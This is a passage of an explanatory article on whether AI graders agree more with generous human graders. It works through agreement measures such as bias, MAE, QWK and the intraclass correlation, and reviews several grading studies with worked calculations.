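# Do AI graders agree more with generous human graders, and what does human leniency mean for automated assessment?

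## What does it mean for a grader to be lenient, and for a model to agree with one?

Automated assessment is the marking of students' work by software. Research on it goes back to the 1960s, but large language models (LLMs) have made it far easier to use. LLMs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose systems that produce text in reply to written instructions, so anyone who can write instructions can use one to mark an essay, a short answer or a piece of code. An LLM grader is an LLM that takes a student's work and some instructions and returns a score, often with reasons.

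Researchers mostly judge an LLM grader by how closely its scores match human scores. But human graders differ in how generous they are, so the same model can look accurate when compared with one instructor and inaccurate when compared with another. LLM graders may agree more with generous humans, but this remains a hypothesis because no large study seems to have set out to test it. The hypothesis is also easy to state badly, because generosity affects the usual measures of agreement in quite different ways and doesn't affect one of them at all.

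### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs are the student's work, a prompt (the written instruction), usually a rubric that describes the work at each level, and a reference answer if the question has a right answer.

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from the universities of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, and published their prompts in full. Each prompt told the model it was an experienced examiner at the relevant university and asked for a mark out of 100. Depending on the version, the prompt also included short grade boundaries or the whole rubric, the share of earlier work in each degree class, and marking advice, such as judging each criterion separately before choosing a mark. The model returned a mark, a confidence rating and a probability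 for every mark the university permits. Corsi and colleagues told the models to leave their reasoning out of the reply, though a teacher who wants feedback for students would ask for it.

Their models saw no marked examples. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), by contrast, a certified examiner gave ten models sample answers with scores, along with guidance on how to weigh the criteria, before they scored essays by American college students learning Chinese. This matters for any question about generosity because marked examples reflect the standard of whoever marked them. A study therefore tests a model together with its prompt and any examples it was given.

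### Leniency is a comparison between graders

Jiao and colleagues call a rater severe if they consistently give lower scores than other raters, and lenient if they consistently give higher ones. Both terms are relative, so if nobody else grades the same scripts, a grader is neither, or at least can't be shown to be either.

Leniency is also a consistent tendency rather than an occasional soft mark, and it is only one kind of grading error. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), a standard introduction to the subject, covers four others: keeping to the middle of the scale, scoring at random, letting an overall impression affect the scores for separate criteria (the halo effect), and being harsher on some students or tasks than on others. A lenient grader may have none of these other faults, since someone who adds ten marks to every essay still puts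 the essays in the right order.

High grades alone do not show that a grader is lenient. In Corsi and colleagues' data, the average human mark was 68.0 at Cambridge, 62.6 at Nottingham and 62.5 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge markers may have been more generous, or the Cambridge work may have been better. The tasks also differed (examination answers at Cambridge, coursework at the other two), and the students had volunteered their work, so the samples may not represent their year groups. The averages cannot separate these explanations. A clearer test would have markers from the different universities grade the same scripts.

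The same problem makes it a weak test of the hypothesis to compare a model's agreement with instructors in a high-grading course and in a low-grading one. The model could agree more with instructors in the high-grading course for reasons other than their generosity.

### How much human markers differ

Human markers disagree quite a lot, at least in universities. Corsi and colleagues collected figures from older studies of degree-level marking. On one British psychology degree, the first marker's marks and the second marker's had a correlation as low as 0.47 in one compulsory unit and as high as 0.93 in another. A correlation of 1 means two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation was lower for optional units, sometimes too low to distinguish from chance. In another study, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers without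 seeing each other's marks, and their correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two markers have in common, so markers with a correlation of 0.47 shared a little over a fifth.

These figures show how much markers disagree about which work is better, not how lenient they are. Two markers could correlate at 0.93 even if one always gave ten marks more than the other.

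There is less direct evidence on severity, and it suggests smaller differences among people trained on a common guide. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used ASAP, a public collection of American school essays, each scored by two trained people. On each of four essay sets, the two raters' averages differed by only 0.7 to 1.0 per cent of the score range, yet their scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77. So two people can be almost equally generous on average and still disagree about many individual essays. Eckes (2020) studied ten raters who scored short answers in a language test's listening section, a task that requires less personal judgement than scoring essays. The raters still differed significantly in severity, though less than raters typically do in writing or speaking tests.

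Unlike ASAP's raters, university instructors rarely train together on a scoring guide, so their generosity probably differs by more than one mark in a hundred. The size of the difference will vary by department.

All this makes human marks an unreliable benchmark. According to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), most studies of LLM essay scoring treat human ratings as the benchmark. Yet human raters disagree among themselves. The term "reference grade" is useful because it means only the human grade that a model's score is compared with, and allows that another human might have given a different one.

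### Five essays and three graders

Suppose a strict grader, a generous grader and a model all mark the same five essays.

| Grader | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| Generous | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Model | 58 | 63 | 68 | 73 | 78 | 68 |

All three agree completely about the order of the essays and about the distances between them. They differ only in generosity. The common measures of agreement nevertheless give very different pictures:

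| Measure | Model against strict | Model against generous | Generous against strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +8 | −2 | +10 |
| Mean absolute error | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement within 3 marks | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Bias is the average of model score minus human score, so a positive value means that the model is more generous on average. It is the only measure in the table that shows direction, but errors of +10 and −10 cancel, so bias can be zero even when the model makes large errors. Mean absolute error (MAE) avoids this cancellation by averaging the size of each gap regardless of direction.

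The correlation is 1 in every column. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, state that adding a constant to one set of scores, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged, so giving everybody ten extra marks does not affect it. Sunkavalli found twelve models whose correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but whose average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A study that reports only correlations therefore provides no evidence about whether a grader is generous or severe.

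Exact agreement is the share of scores that match to the mark. This is a coarse measure on a 100-point scale, and in the example it treats a difference of two marks the same as a difference of eight. Many researchers therefore also count scores that fall within a set distance of each other. Corsi and colleagues allowed a difference of up to three marks. With that allowance, the model in the example agrees with the generous grader on every score and with the strict grader on none.

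Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) needs more explanation. It is the most common measure in the field, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. Its formula is

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,p_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,q_{ab}}.$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the share of essays to which one grader gave grade $a$ and the other grade $b$, and $q_{ab}$ is the share expected if their grades were independent. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the gap between the two grades, so one gap of four grades counts as much as sixteen gaps of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

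For the model and the strict grader, every gap is 8 marks, so the average squared gap is 64. Shuffling the marks at random would raise that average to 164, the sum of the two variances (50 each) and the squared difference between the means (64). QWK is therefore 1 − 64/164, or 0.61. With the generous grader, it is 1 − 4/104, or 0.96. The two humans reach only 0.50 with each other, so the model agrees with each of them better than they agree with each other, simply because its marks fall between theirs. For comparison, the two certified examiners in the study by Jiao and colleagues reached between 0.57 and 0.87 for overall scores on four writing tasks.

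QWK falls when two graders differ in generosity, but a low QWK doesn't show that generosity is the cause. A model that is 8 marks too harsh gets the same 0.61 as one that is 8 marks too generous, and an unbiased model that ranks the essays poorly might get 0.61 too. The value also depends on how distances between grades are counted. The figures above count them in marks. Corsi and colleagues instead listed the distinct marks that occur in the data and counted steps along that list, which gives 0.65 and 0.94 for the example. When scores cluster near their average, the correction for chance can also make QWK misleadingly high or low. Both the human and the LLM scores in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) clustered this way, so the paper also reported agreement within one point.

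Normalised QWK divides QWK by the highest value that the two graders' sets of marks would allow. In the example it is 1 against both humans, because the rankings match perfectly. Reporting only this version removes differences in generosity from the comparison.

### Where the gap comes from

In the example, generosity is the only source of disagreement. Real graders also differ in how widely they spread their marks and in how they order the work. An identity that Yan and colleagues prove as a preliminary to their work on training neural networks separates these sources exactly. Write $\mu_m$ and $\mu_h$ for the average marks of the model and the human, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ for their standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. Then

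$$\text{mean squared gap} = (\mu_m-\mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_m-\sigma_h)^2 + 2\,\sigma_m\sigma_h(1-\rho).$$

The proof has two steps. The average square of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. If the numbers are the gaps between the model's marks and the human's, their average is $\mu_m-\mu_h$ and their variance is $\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2-2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h$, which rearranges into the remaining two terms. The identity holds for any two sets of marks, whether people or models produced them.

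For the five essays, the spreads are equal and the correlation is 1, so the total comes only from the difference in means, which gives 64 against the strict grader and 4 against the generous one. If the model's correlation with both humans were 0.6, a more realistic figure, the correlation term would add 40 to each total, making them 104 and 44. The model would still be closer to the generous grader, but the ratio between the totals would drop from 16 to about 2.4. A model's generosity therefore matters less to its measured accuracy when the model is worse at ranking work.

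Published figures allow a rough check on how much of the gap comes from average generosity. In Corsi and colleagues' study of three models and three universities, the squared bias is between 1 and 26 per cent of the mean squared gap. For Sunkavalli's twelve models, which graded practice essays for Brazil's national ENEM examination, it is between 2 and 60 per cent. The difference in generosity therefore accounts for most of the error for some models and very little of it for others, so no single account of leniency will explain agreement in every case.

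The identity also gives the condition under which a model matches a generous grader better. Let $\mu_s$ be the strict grader's average and $\mu_g$ the generous grader's. Suppose the two humans spread their marks equally widely and correlate equally well with the model. The terms for spread and correlation are then the same for both, and the model is closer to the generous grader exactly when

$$(\mu_m-\mu_s)^2 > (\mu_m-\mu_g)^2.$$

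Subtracting the right side from the left and factorising gives $(\mu_g-\mu_s)(2\mu_m-\mu_s-\mu_g) > 0$. Since $\mu_g$ is larger than $\mu_s$, this comes down to

$$\mu_m > \frac{\mu_s+\mu_g}{2}.$$

We can call this the midpoint rule. In the example, the midpoint is 65 and the model averages 68, so it matches the generous grader better. If it had averaged 62, with everything else the same, it would have matched the strict one better. The rule also holds for QWK if we count distances in marks and the correlation is positive. A model that averaged 85 would be far more generous than either human, but it would still count as closer to the generous one.

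Under these conditions, "the model agrees more with generous graders" means only that the model's average score is above the midpoint between the two humans' averages. The model need not have learned to read essays the way a generous grader does.

The conditions do matter. If the means and spreads in the example stay the same, but the model correlates at 0.8 with the strict grader and 0.2 with the generous one, the mean squared gap is 84 for both. The model's closer agreement with the strict grader's ranking exactly offsets the larger difference between their average marks. This required a large difference in correlation because the two humans' averages were ten marks apart. For graders whose averages differ by one or two marks, a slight difference in correlation would be enough. Unequal spreads can also make the rule fail, which is a concern with models that compress their marks into a narrow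 band.

### Separating the grader from the work

Comparing averages works when everyone has marked everything. In a real course each grader sees only some of the work, and the piles may differ in quality. The standard tool for this situation is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. A "facet" is anything that affects the score, such as the student, the task or the grader. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a compact version, which in simpler notation reads:

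$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = a - d - s - h_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a particular grader gives a particular student grade $k$ on a particular task, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability of the grade just below, so the left side is the log odds of grade $k$ rather than grade $k-1$. On the right side, $a$ is the student's ability, $d$ the difficulty of the task, $s$ the severity of the grader, and $h_k$ the difficulty of the step from grade $k-1$ up to grade $k$, all measured on one scale in logits. The contributions add up, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* explains, so a more severe grader lowers the odds of the higher grade just as a harder task does.

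Suppose a student's ability is one logit above the difficulty of the task, and the step difficulty is zero. With a strict grader whose severity is +0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, and the higher grade is about 1.6 times as likely as the lower one. With a generous grader whose severity is −0.5, the log-odds are 1.5, and the higher grade is about 4.5 times as likely for the same work. Once an analyst has estimated each grader's severity, they can work out what a student would have received from a grader of average severity. *Evaluation von Beurteilungen*, a German overview of methods for checking ratings, lists such "fair measures" among the main goals of the approach.

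The formula also shows why high grades do not prove leniency. If every grader marks only their own class, raising both a class's estimated ability and its grader's estimated severity by half a logit leaves every predicted grade unchanged. One therefore cannot tell from the grades alone whether a good class had a strict grader or a weaker class had a lenient one. Telling these apart requires some overlap, such as a sample of scripts that two graders both mark. An LLM that marks every class could also provide the link, but only if its severity stays constant from class to class, which one would have to check first.

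The model makes assumptions that real graders can violate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains that the basic form assumes all graders are equally consistent. Analysts also typically treat a grader's severity as the same for every student and throughout grading, but people tire and may be harder on some students than on others. Analysts therefore look at fit statistics, which compare the variation in a grader's scores with the variation the model predicts. The expected value is 1, and Jiao and colleagues accepted values from 0.7 to 1.3. A very low value can point to a grader who keeps to the middle of the scale. In the Rasch tradition, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), poor fit is information about the raters, the items or the thing being measured, and analysts should investigate it rather than adjust the model until it fits.

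Comparing the leniency of an LLM and a person also requires putting both on the same scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which concerns ratings of text summaries, fits its statistical model separately to human and LLM raters. This is a sensible way to learn who is strict within each group, but each analysis has its own zero, so it does not by itself give the distance between a particular human and a particular LLM. Jiao and colleagues put their two examiners and ten models into a single analysis of the same 120 pieces of writing. Sunkavalli used the pooled human score as the zero point, then checked the effect of using the average of the models instead. The order of the models and the distances between them stayed the same, and only the statements about which models were stricter than the humans depended on the choice of zero.

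## When several people grade the same work, which of them does the model match?

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to have several people and a model mark the same work, then compare the model with each person. This requires each person's average mark, the model's average mark, and the model's agreement with each person. Few studies include all three. In those that come closest, models matched the more generous human better in some cases and the stricter one in others. In two studies, the same model did both, depending on how the researchers used it.

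### Three surgeons and six models

Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, ran a pilot modelled on the oral examination that certifies American general surgeons. Six LLMs, rather than students, worked through three cases (a hernia, a blocked bowel and a suspected appendicitis), producing 18 responses. The same six LLMs and three senior surgeons then graded every response from 0 to 3.

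| Grader | Mean | Standard deviation | Closer in average to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 2.72 | 0.46 | |
| Gemini | 2.67 | 0.69 | Surgeon 1 |
| ChatGPT | 2.61 | 0.70 | Surgeon 1 |
| Grok | 2.61 | 0.70 | Surgeon 1 |
| Surgeon 3 | 2.56 | 0.62 | |
| DeepSeek | 2.44 | 0.62 | Surgeon 2 |
| OpenEvidence | 2.44 | 0.62 | Surgeon 2 |
| Sonnet | 2.33 | 0.59 | Surgeon 2 |
| Surgeon 2 | 2.22 | 0.81 | |

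The midpoint between the most generous surgeon's average and the strictest surgeon's is 2.47. Three models average above it and three below, so three are closer to each surgeon. This split is fragile, because one more point on a single response would have raised DeepSeek's average to 2.50 and put it on the other side of the midpoint. The same is true of OpenEvidence. If we include Surgeon 3, who falls between those two surgeons, four of the six models are closest to Surgeon 3.

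The models' averages also include grades for their own answers. Five of the six models graded their own answers higher than the other models did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

A bigger problem with using the midpoint rule here is that the surgeons disagreed about which responses were better. Huang and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of −0.92 for the three surgeons. Alpha measures how far a panel's scores rise and fall together, and a negative value means that they tended to move in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues note that this can happen by chance with only three graders. Differences in overall severity accounted for 5.6 per cent of the variation in scores, while disagreement over which examinee did better accounted for 36 per cent. The midpoint rule assumes that a model correlates equally well with both graders, which is hard to take for granted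 when they rank the work so differently.

Huang and colleagues report agreement for whole panels rather than for each pairing of a model with a surgeon. Their pass/fail figures are also hard to use. The paper reports that graders split between pass and fail on 17 responses, which would require at least 17 failing grades, but that they gave only 14 in total.

When most work earns high marks, however, a raw percentage of exact matches can favour the generous grader even if the model has no ability to judge the work. The study's published means and standard deviations are enough to work out how often each grader gave each grade. Surgeon 1 gave thirteen 3s and five 2s, while Surgeon 2 gave eight 3s, six 2s and four 1s. If Gemini had assigned its own grades to the responses at random, it would still have matched Surgeon 1 exactly on about 59 per cent of them, and Surgeon 2 on only 41 per cent.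 For Sonnet, whose average is closer to Surgeon 2's, the figures are 44 and 37 per cent. All six models would match Surgeon 1, the generous grader, more often by chance, because Surgeon 1's grades and the models' grades both cluster at the top of the scale. Measures that correct for chance, such as kappa, are meant to remove this advantage.

### An instructor and the students' peers

*Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (Impey, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) is an older study that offers a cleaner contrast. It used 120 answers from three free online astronomy courses, ten for each of twelve questions. The students' peers had already graded the answers as part of the course, and each peer grade was the median of three or four scores. An instructor also graded them without seeing any other grades. GPT-4, since superseded, graded every answer under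 three conditions: with the instructor's model answer only, with that answer and the instructor's rubric, and with that answer and a rubric GPT-4 had written itself.

The peers' average was higher than the instructor's on ten of the twelve questions. Converting the published averages to percentages and giving each question equal weight produces this ordering:

| Grader | Average |
|---|---|
| Instructor | 73% |
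| GPT-4, model answer and instructor's rubric | 76% |
| GPT-4, model answer and its own rubric | 77% |
| GPT-4, model answer only | 82% |
| Peers | 85% |

The midpoint between the instructor's and the peers' grades is 79 per cent. GPT-4's grades fell on the peers' side of it when the model had only the model answer, and on the instructor's side when it also had a rubric. Impey and colleagues' significance tests give the same result. With the model answer only, GPT-4's grades differed significantly from the instructor's but not from the peers', and with either rubric the reverse was true.

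The first of these results supports the hypothesis and the second contradicts it, even though the model, answers and people were the same. But both results mainly concern the level of the grades, which is weak evidence of agreement about individual students. Impey and colleagues did check individual assignments for GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric. The differences between GPT-4's grades and the instructor's had a standard deviation of 15 to 22 percentage points, depending on the course, compared with 20 to 27 for the differences between the peers' grades and the instructor's. They don't report matching figures for GPT-4 against the peers, which is the comparison most needed to test the hypothesis.

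Most students in these courses received full marks from their peers, so Impey and colleagues picked answers that covered the full range of peer grades. This selection includes some answers that got low grades because the peers grading them happened to be harsh, so the sample probably understates how generous the peers usually were. Peers are not always more generous than instructors, though. In an earlier study of 300 assignments from the same astronomy course, the peers' average grade was slightly lower than the instructor's.

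Agreement with a generous grader is not always good. The instructor judged one answer largely incorrect; it was very long and full of irrelevant material. The peers gave it full credit, and GPT-4 also scored it much higher than the instructor did. The peers and GPT-4 may have made the same mistake, which any of the usual measures would count as agreement.

### Two instructors and 930 answers

*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) provides the most informative test. Two instructors and a ChatGPT model, o4-mini-high, used the same rubric to score 930 written answers from three university courses on prompt engineering, Photoshop design and AI video production. The rubric had five criteria worth up to 3 points each.

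One instructor was stricter than the other by 0.65 points out of 15. The model's average fell between theirs, a little closer to the strict instructor's. The midpoint rule therefore predicts better agreement with the strict instructor, but the model agreed better with the generous one on every measure except bias.

| Measure | Model and strict instructor | Model and generous instructor | The two instructors |
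|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Correlation | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) also measures how consistently two graders score the same work. The form that Kim and colleagues used falls when the graders rank the work differently or spread their marks differently but, like correlation, ignores a constant difference in generosity. MAE counts that difference, and the model is also closer to the generous instructor on this measure.

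So which condition of the midpoint rule failed? The published figures are detailed enough to find out. For any two graders, the ICC satisfies

$$\text{variance of the gaps} = (\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)(1-\text{ICC}),$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their marks. Kim and colleagues report limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95 per cent of the gaps between two graders, and its width gives the variance of the gaps. Three pairs of graders then give three equations for three unknown spreads. Solving them gives standard deviations of about 3.4 points for the model, 3.0 for the generous instructor and 2.5 for the strict one. We can put these into the identity that splits the mean squared gap into three parts:

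| Source of the gap | Strict instructor | Generous instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Difference in spread | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Imperfect correlation | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Mean squared gap | 5.5 | 5.1 |

The generous instructor agreed more closely with the model because this instructor used more of the scale than the strict one did, and the model used even more. The difference in average generosity slightly reduced this advantage. The model's marks also correlated more strongly with the generous instructor's, but that instructor's wider spread cancelled the benefit in this calculation. So the study shows the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, but not because the model was as generous as the generous instructor.

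In the surgery pilot, the most generous of the three surgeons had the narrowest spread of marks, and there is no reason to assume that generous graders usually spread their marks more widely.

The results by course support the same conclusion. The model's average was 0.44 points above the midpoint between the two instructors' averages in prompt engineering, but 0.50 below it in Photoshop design and 0.59 below it in video production. If the same instructor was stricter in all three courses, which the paper does not report, the model's average was closer to the generous instructor's in the first course and to the strict instructor's in the other two. Yet its ICC was higher with the generous instructor in every course (0.81 against 0.74, 0.81 against 0.69, and 0.71 against 0.55). This ICC is unaffected by differences in average marks, so the pattern suggests some consistent similarity in how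 the model and the generous instructor ordered or spread their marks. MAE against each instructor by course would test generosity better, but the paper gives it only for the courses combined.

### One model, two ways of grading

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) studied an exam that students take as a typed conversation with an LLM. One copy of GPT-5.2 asked the questions, while another, hidden from the student, tracked the answers against a rubric and awarded one of four grades. Under the rubric, students earned full credit only for knowledge they offered without detailed prompting.

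After the course, Challen and Zilles had two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.2, grade the finished transcripts from scratch. The live grader had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, but Claude gave it to only 2. The two models agreed exactly with each other on 65 per cent of attempts, but each agreed with the live grader on only about a third. One of them was the same model as the live grader, so the grading procedure explains more of the difference than the choice of model.

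Both authors also graded ten of the transcripts without seeing the machine grades. One was lenient and gave higher grades than either model gave the finished transcripts. The other, who had designed the system and its rubrics, was stricter and gave grades that overlapped with the models'. GPT-5.2's grades were closer to the lenient author's when it graded during the conversation and to the strict author's when it graded afterwards.

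This study is small, and its ten transcripts deliberately included more disagreements than a random sample would. Challen and Zilles do not report an average for each grader, so readers cannot calculate a midpoint. The two differed over whether to average the grades for the parts of an exam or follow the official policy of using the lowest one. Applying a single rule to both sets of grades halved the disagreement. Some of one grader's apparent generosity therefore came from reading the instructions differently, and a model could match a generous grader simply by reading them the same way.

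### Studies that cannot tell

Several other studies compare a model with more than one person but leave out something the test needs, often how generous each person was. In *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation*, Leong, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) had three examiners and a customised GPT-4 grade 84 short answers from trainee anaesthetists in Singapore. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance but treats all disagreements as equally serious. The model's kappa was 0.16 with one examiner, 0.19 with another and 0.43 with the third. This would support the hypothesis if the third examiner was the most generous and contradict it if that examiner was the strictest, but the paper does not report the examiners' averages.

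*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, a study of graduate literature reviews, has the same gap. All three models came within one point of assessor F on more than half of their scores, but did so less reliably with the other two main assessors. The essays and scores are public, so anyone could calculate how generous each assessor was and test whether the models agree more with the generous ones.

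*AI-simulated clinical consultations* contains a stronger hint that models agree more with lenient graders. A model called ExaminerGPT and three clinicians graded simulated consultations in which another model played the doctor. ExaminerGPT's kappa with the clinicians was 0.54, 0.36 and 0.26, and it did worst in cases that called for stricter marking. We would expect these results from a lenient model that agrees more with lenient people, but they don't show that the clinician with the highest kappa was the most lenient.

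*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants in a university course on mathematical proofs, using 30 submissions of five parts each. The model chose the same rubric item for solution quality as the graduate assistant on 67 per cent of the parts and the same as the undergraduate on 63 per cent, a difference of seven decisions out of 150. The model often marked errors more harshly than either group, so under the midpoint rule it should agree more with the stricter group. The paper does not report which group was stricter.

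Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, had two people each grade the same 30 answers to a programming question twice. One averaged 6.8 and 7.1 points out of 15, and the other 9.0 and 8.8. This stable difference of about two points would be ideal for testing whether models agree more with generous graders, but the study compares the models with these graders by correlation, which doesn't change when a grader gives consistently higher marks.

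Han and Zheng (2026), in *AI and human scoring for postgraduate writing*, found that a customised ChatGPT generally gave higher scores than four human markers did on the same 97 assignments. If its average was higher than all four of theirs, then by the midpoint rule it should be closest to the most generous marker. This prediction is based only on the averages, and the markers also varied in consistency, which could change the result.

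Other data can't show whether a model is closer to the more generous grader. In one task in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), the two human raters were about equally generous, averaging 8.02 and 8.04. Llama-3 averaged 6.05, well below both. Gray and Fragoso-Diaz's *Adoption of Large Language Model for Improving Grading Timing* (2026) compared ChatGPT's grades for 69 ethics papers with grades that two instructors agreed on after grading independently. The agreed grades averaged about 3.3 out of 4 and the model's about 2.6. Merging the instructors' grades gives a steadier reference grade, but it hides whether the model was closer to one of them.

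### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even where a model clearly agrees more with the generous grader, generosity may not be the reason.

The first difficulty is that these studies have few graders. Kim and colleagues had 930 answers, enough to be fairly confident that the model agreed more with one instructor than with the other. But with only two instructors, the model would agree more with the generous one about half the time even if generosity had no effect on agreement. Grading more answers would not change this. With three graders, the order of agreement would match the order of generosity by chance one time in six. A few small studies with the same result would therefore be weak evidence, and these studies do not all have the same result.

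A strict grader may also be an inconsistent one. Take the strict and generous graders from the earlier example, who averaged 60 and 70, and suppose a model averages exactly 65. Let all three spread their marks equally, with a variance of 50. If the strict grader is erratic and correlates at 0.5 with the model, while the generous one correlates at 0.8, the mean squared gaps are

$$25 + 2(50)(1-0.5) = 75 \quad\text{and}\quad 25 + 2(50)(1-0.8) = 45.$$

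The model appears to favour the generous grader, even though the difference in averages adds 25 to both totals. If the generous grader had been the erratic one, the model would have appeared to favour the strict grader. This confusion can arise in small panels. The strictest surgeon in the pilot also had the widest spread of grades, and with 18 responses it is hard to tell a demanding standard from an unusual opinion about a few of them.

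Experience is harder to account for, because more experienced graders are often stricter. The stricter grader in the programming study had five semesters of experience marking the subject, and the more generous one had one. In the astronomy courses, the strict grader was the instructor and the generous ones were students. If a model agrees with the novices, it may share their generosity, or it may miss the same errors.

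Another possible explanation is that a model agrees most with the person whose standard it has been told to apply. GPT-4 moved towards the astronomy instructor when it received that instructor's rubric, and the models that graded whole exam transcripts were closer to the author who had written the rules they applied. That person was the strict grader in both studies, but could just as easily be generous elsewhere. The anaesthesia study is also consistent with this explanation, because the model did not see the mark scheme and its lowest kappa was with the examiner who had written it, although the margin was tiny.

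*GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* uses a better design, in which a teacher supplies the sample solution and marking instructions but is not one of the raters. The human examiners and GPT-4 all work from the same instructions, so none of them has the advantage of having written the standard.

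## Are the models themselves generous?

AI models do not mark generously in general. Some average well above the people they are compared with and others well below. The same model can do either, depending on the subject, the standard of the work and even whether it marks the essays in one chat or in separate ones. By the midpoint rule, a model that marks high enough will be closer to the more lenient of any two humans. This could explain why a particular model agrees with generous graders, but not why models in general would.

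### Twelve models on the same essays

Sunkavalli provides the most thorough measurement of severity. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM examination. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 American school essays from ASAP; the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through. Each model scored every essay three times with the same rubric, and Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data.

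The table gives each model's average minus the human average, as a percentage of the scoring scale. A positive number means the model was more generous than the humans.

| Model | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −6.3 | −16.7 |
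| Claude Sonnet 4 | −10.1 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.7 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 |

Eleven of the twelve models were stricter than the human reference on the Portuguese essays, and all eleven were stricter on the English ones. Llama 3.3, the only lenient model in Portuguese, was stricter than the human reference in English by 19 per cent of the scale.

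Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 219 points out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays. ENEM essays receive separate scores for five competencies, in steps of 40 points, so the gap averages more than one step per competency. Yet the two models' correlations with the human scores are almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53.

The Rasch analysis puts the two models 2.72 logits apart in severity. By this estimate, the odds that an essay gets a given grade rather than the one below are about 15 times as high with Llama 3.3 as with Sonnet 4.6. The estimate should be treated with some caution because the fit statistics ran from 0.11 to 0.78, mostly far below the expected value of 1. One reason for the low values is that each model's five scores for an essay depended on one another more than the analysis assumes. Sunkavalli therefore checked the order of severity against simple averages, which gave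 the same order.

Differences in how severely the models graded accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variation in the Portuguese scores. Real differences between essays accounted for most of the rest, and disagreements between models about particular essays accounted for another 14.3 per cent. On the English essays, the models' average scores were 8 to 15 times as spread out as those of the two trained human raters.

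On each of the four English essay sets, every model averaged below both human raters. The midpoint rule therefore predicts closer agreement with the stricter rater, contrary to the hypothesis. This prediction is weak, though, because the two raters' averages differed by at most about 1 per cent of the scale, and a small difference in how the raters ranked the essays could outweigh that gap.

The English results are better evidence than the Portuguese results that the models were strict. The Portuguese reference scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and the public data do not identify the graders. If those graders were unusually generous, the models would look strict even if they were not. The models also had to give scores without first writing out any reasoning, and they might score differently if they could reason in writing first.

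Even the models' order from strictest to most lenient was only partly stable. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order stayed nearly the same, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some models stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Models above, below and level with the humans

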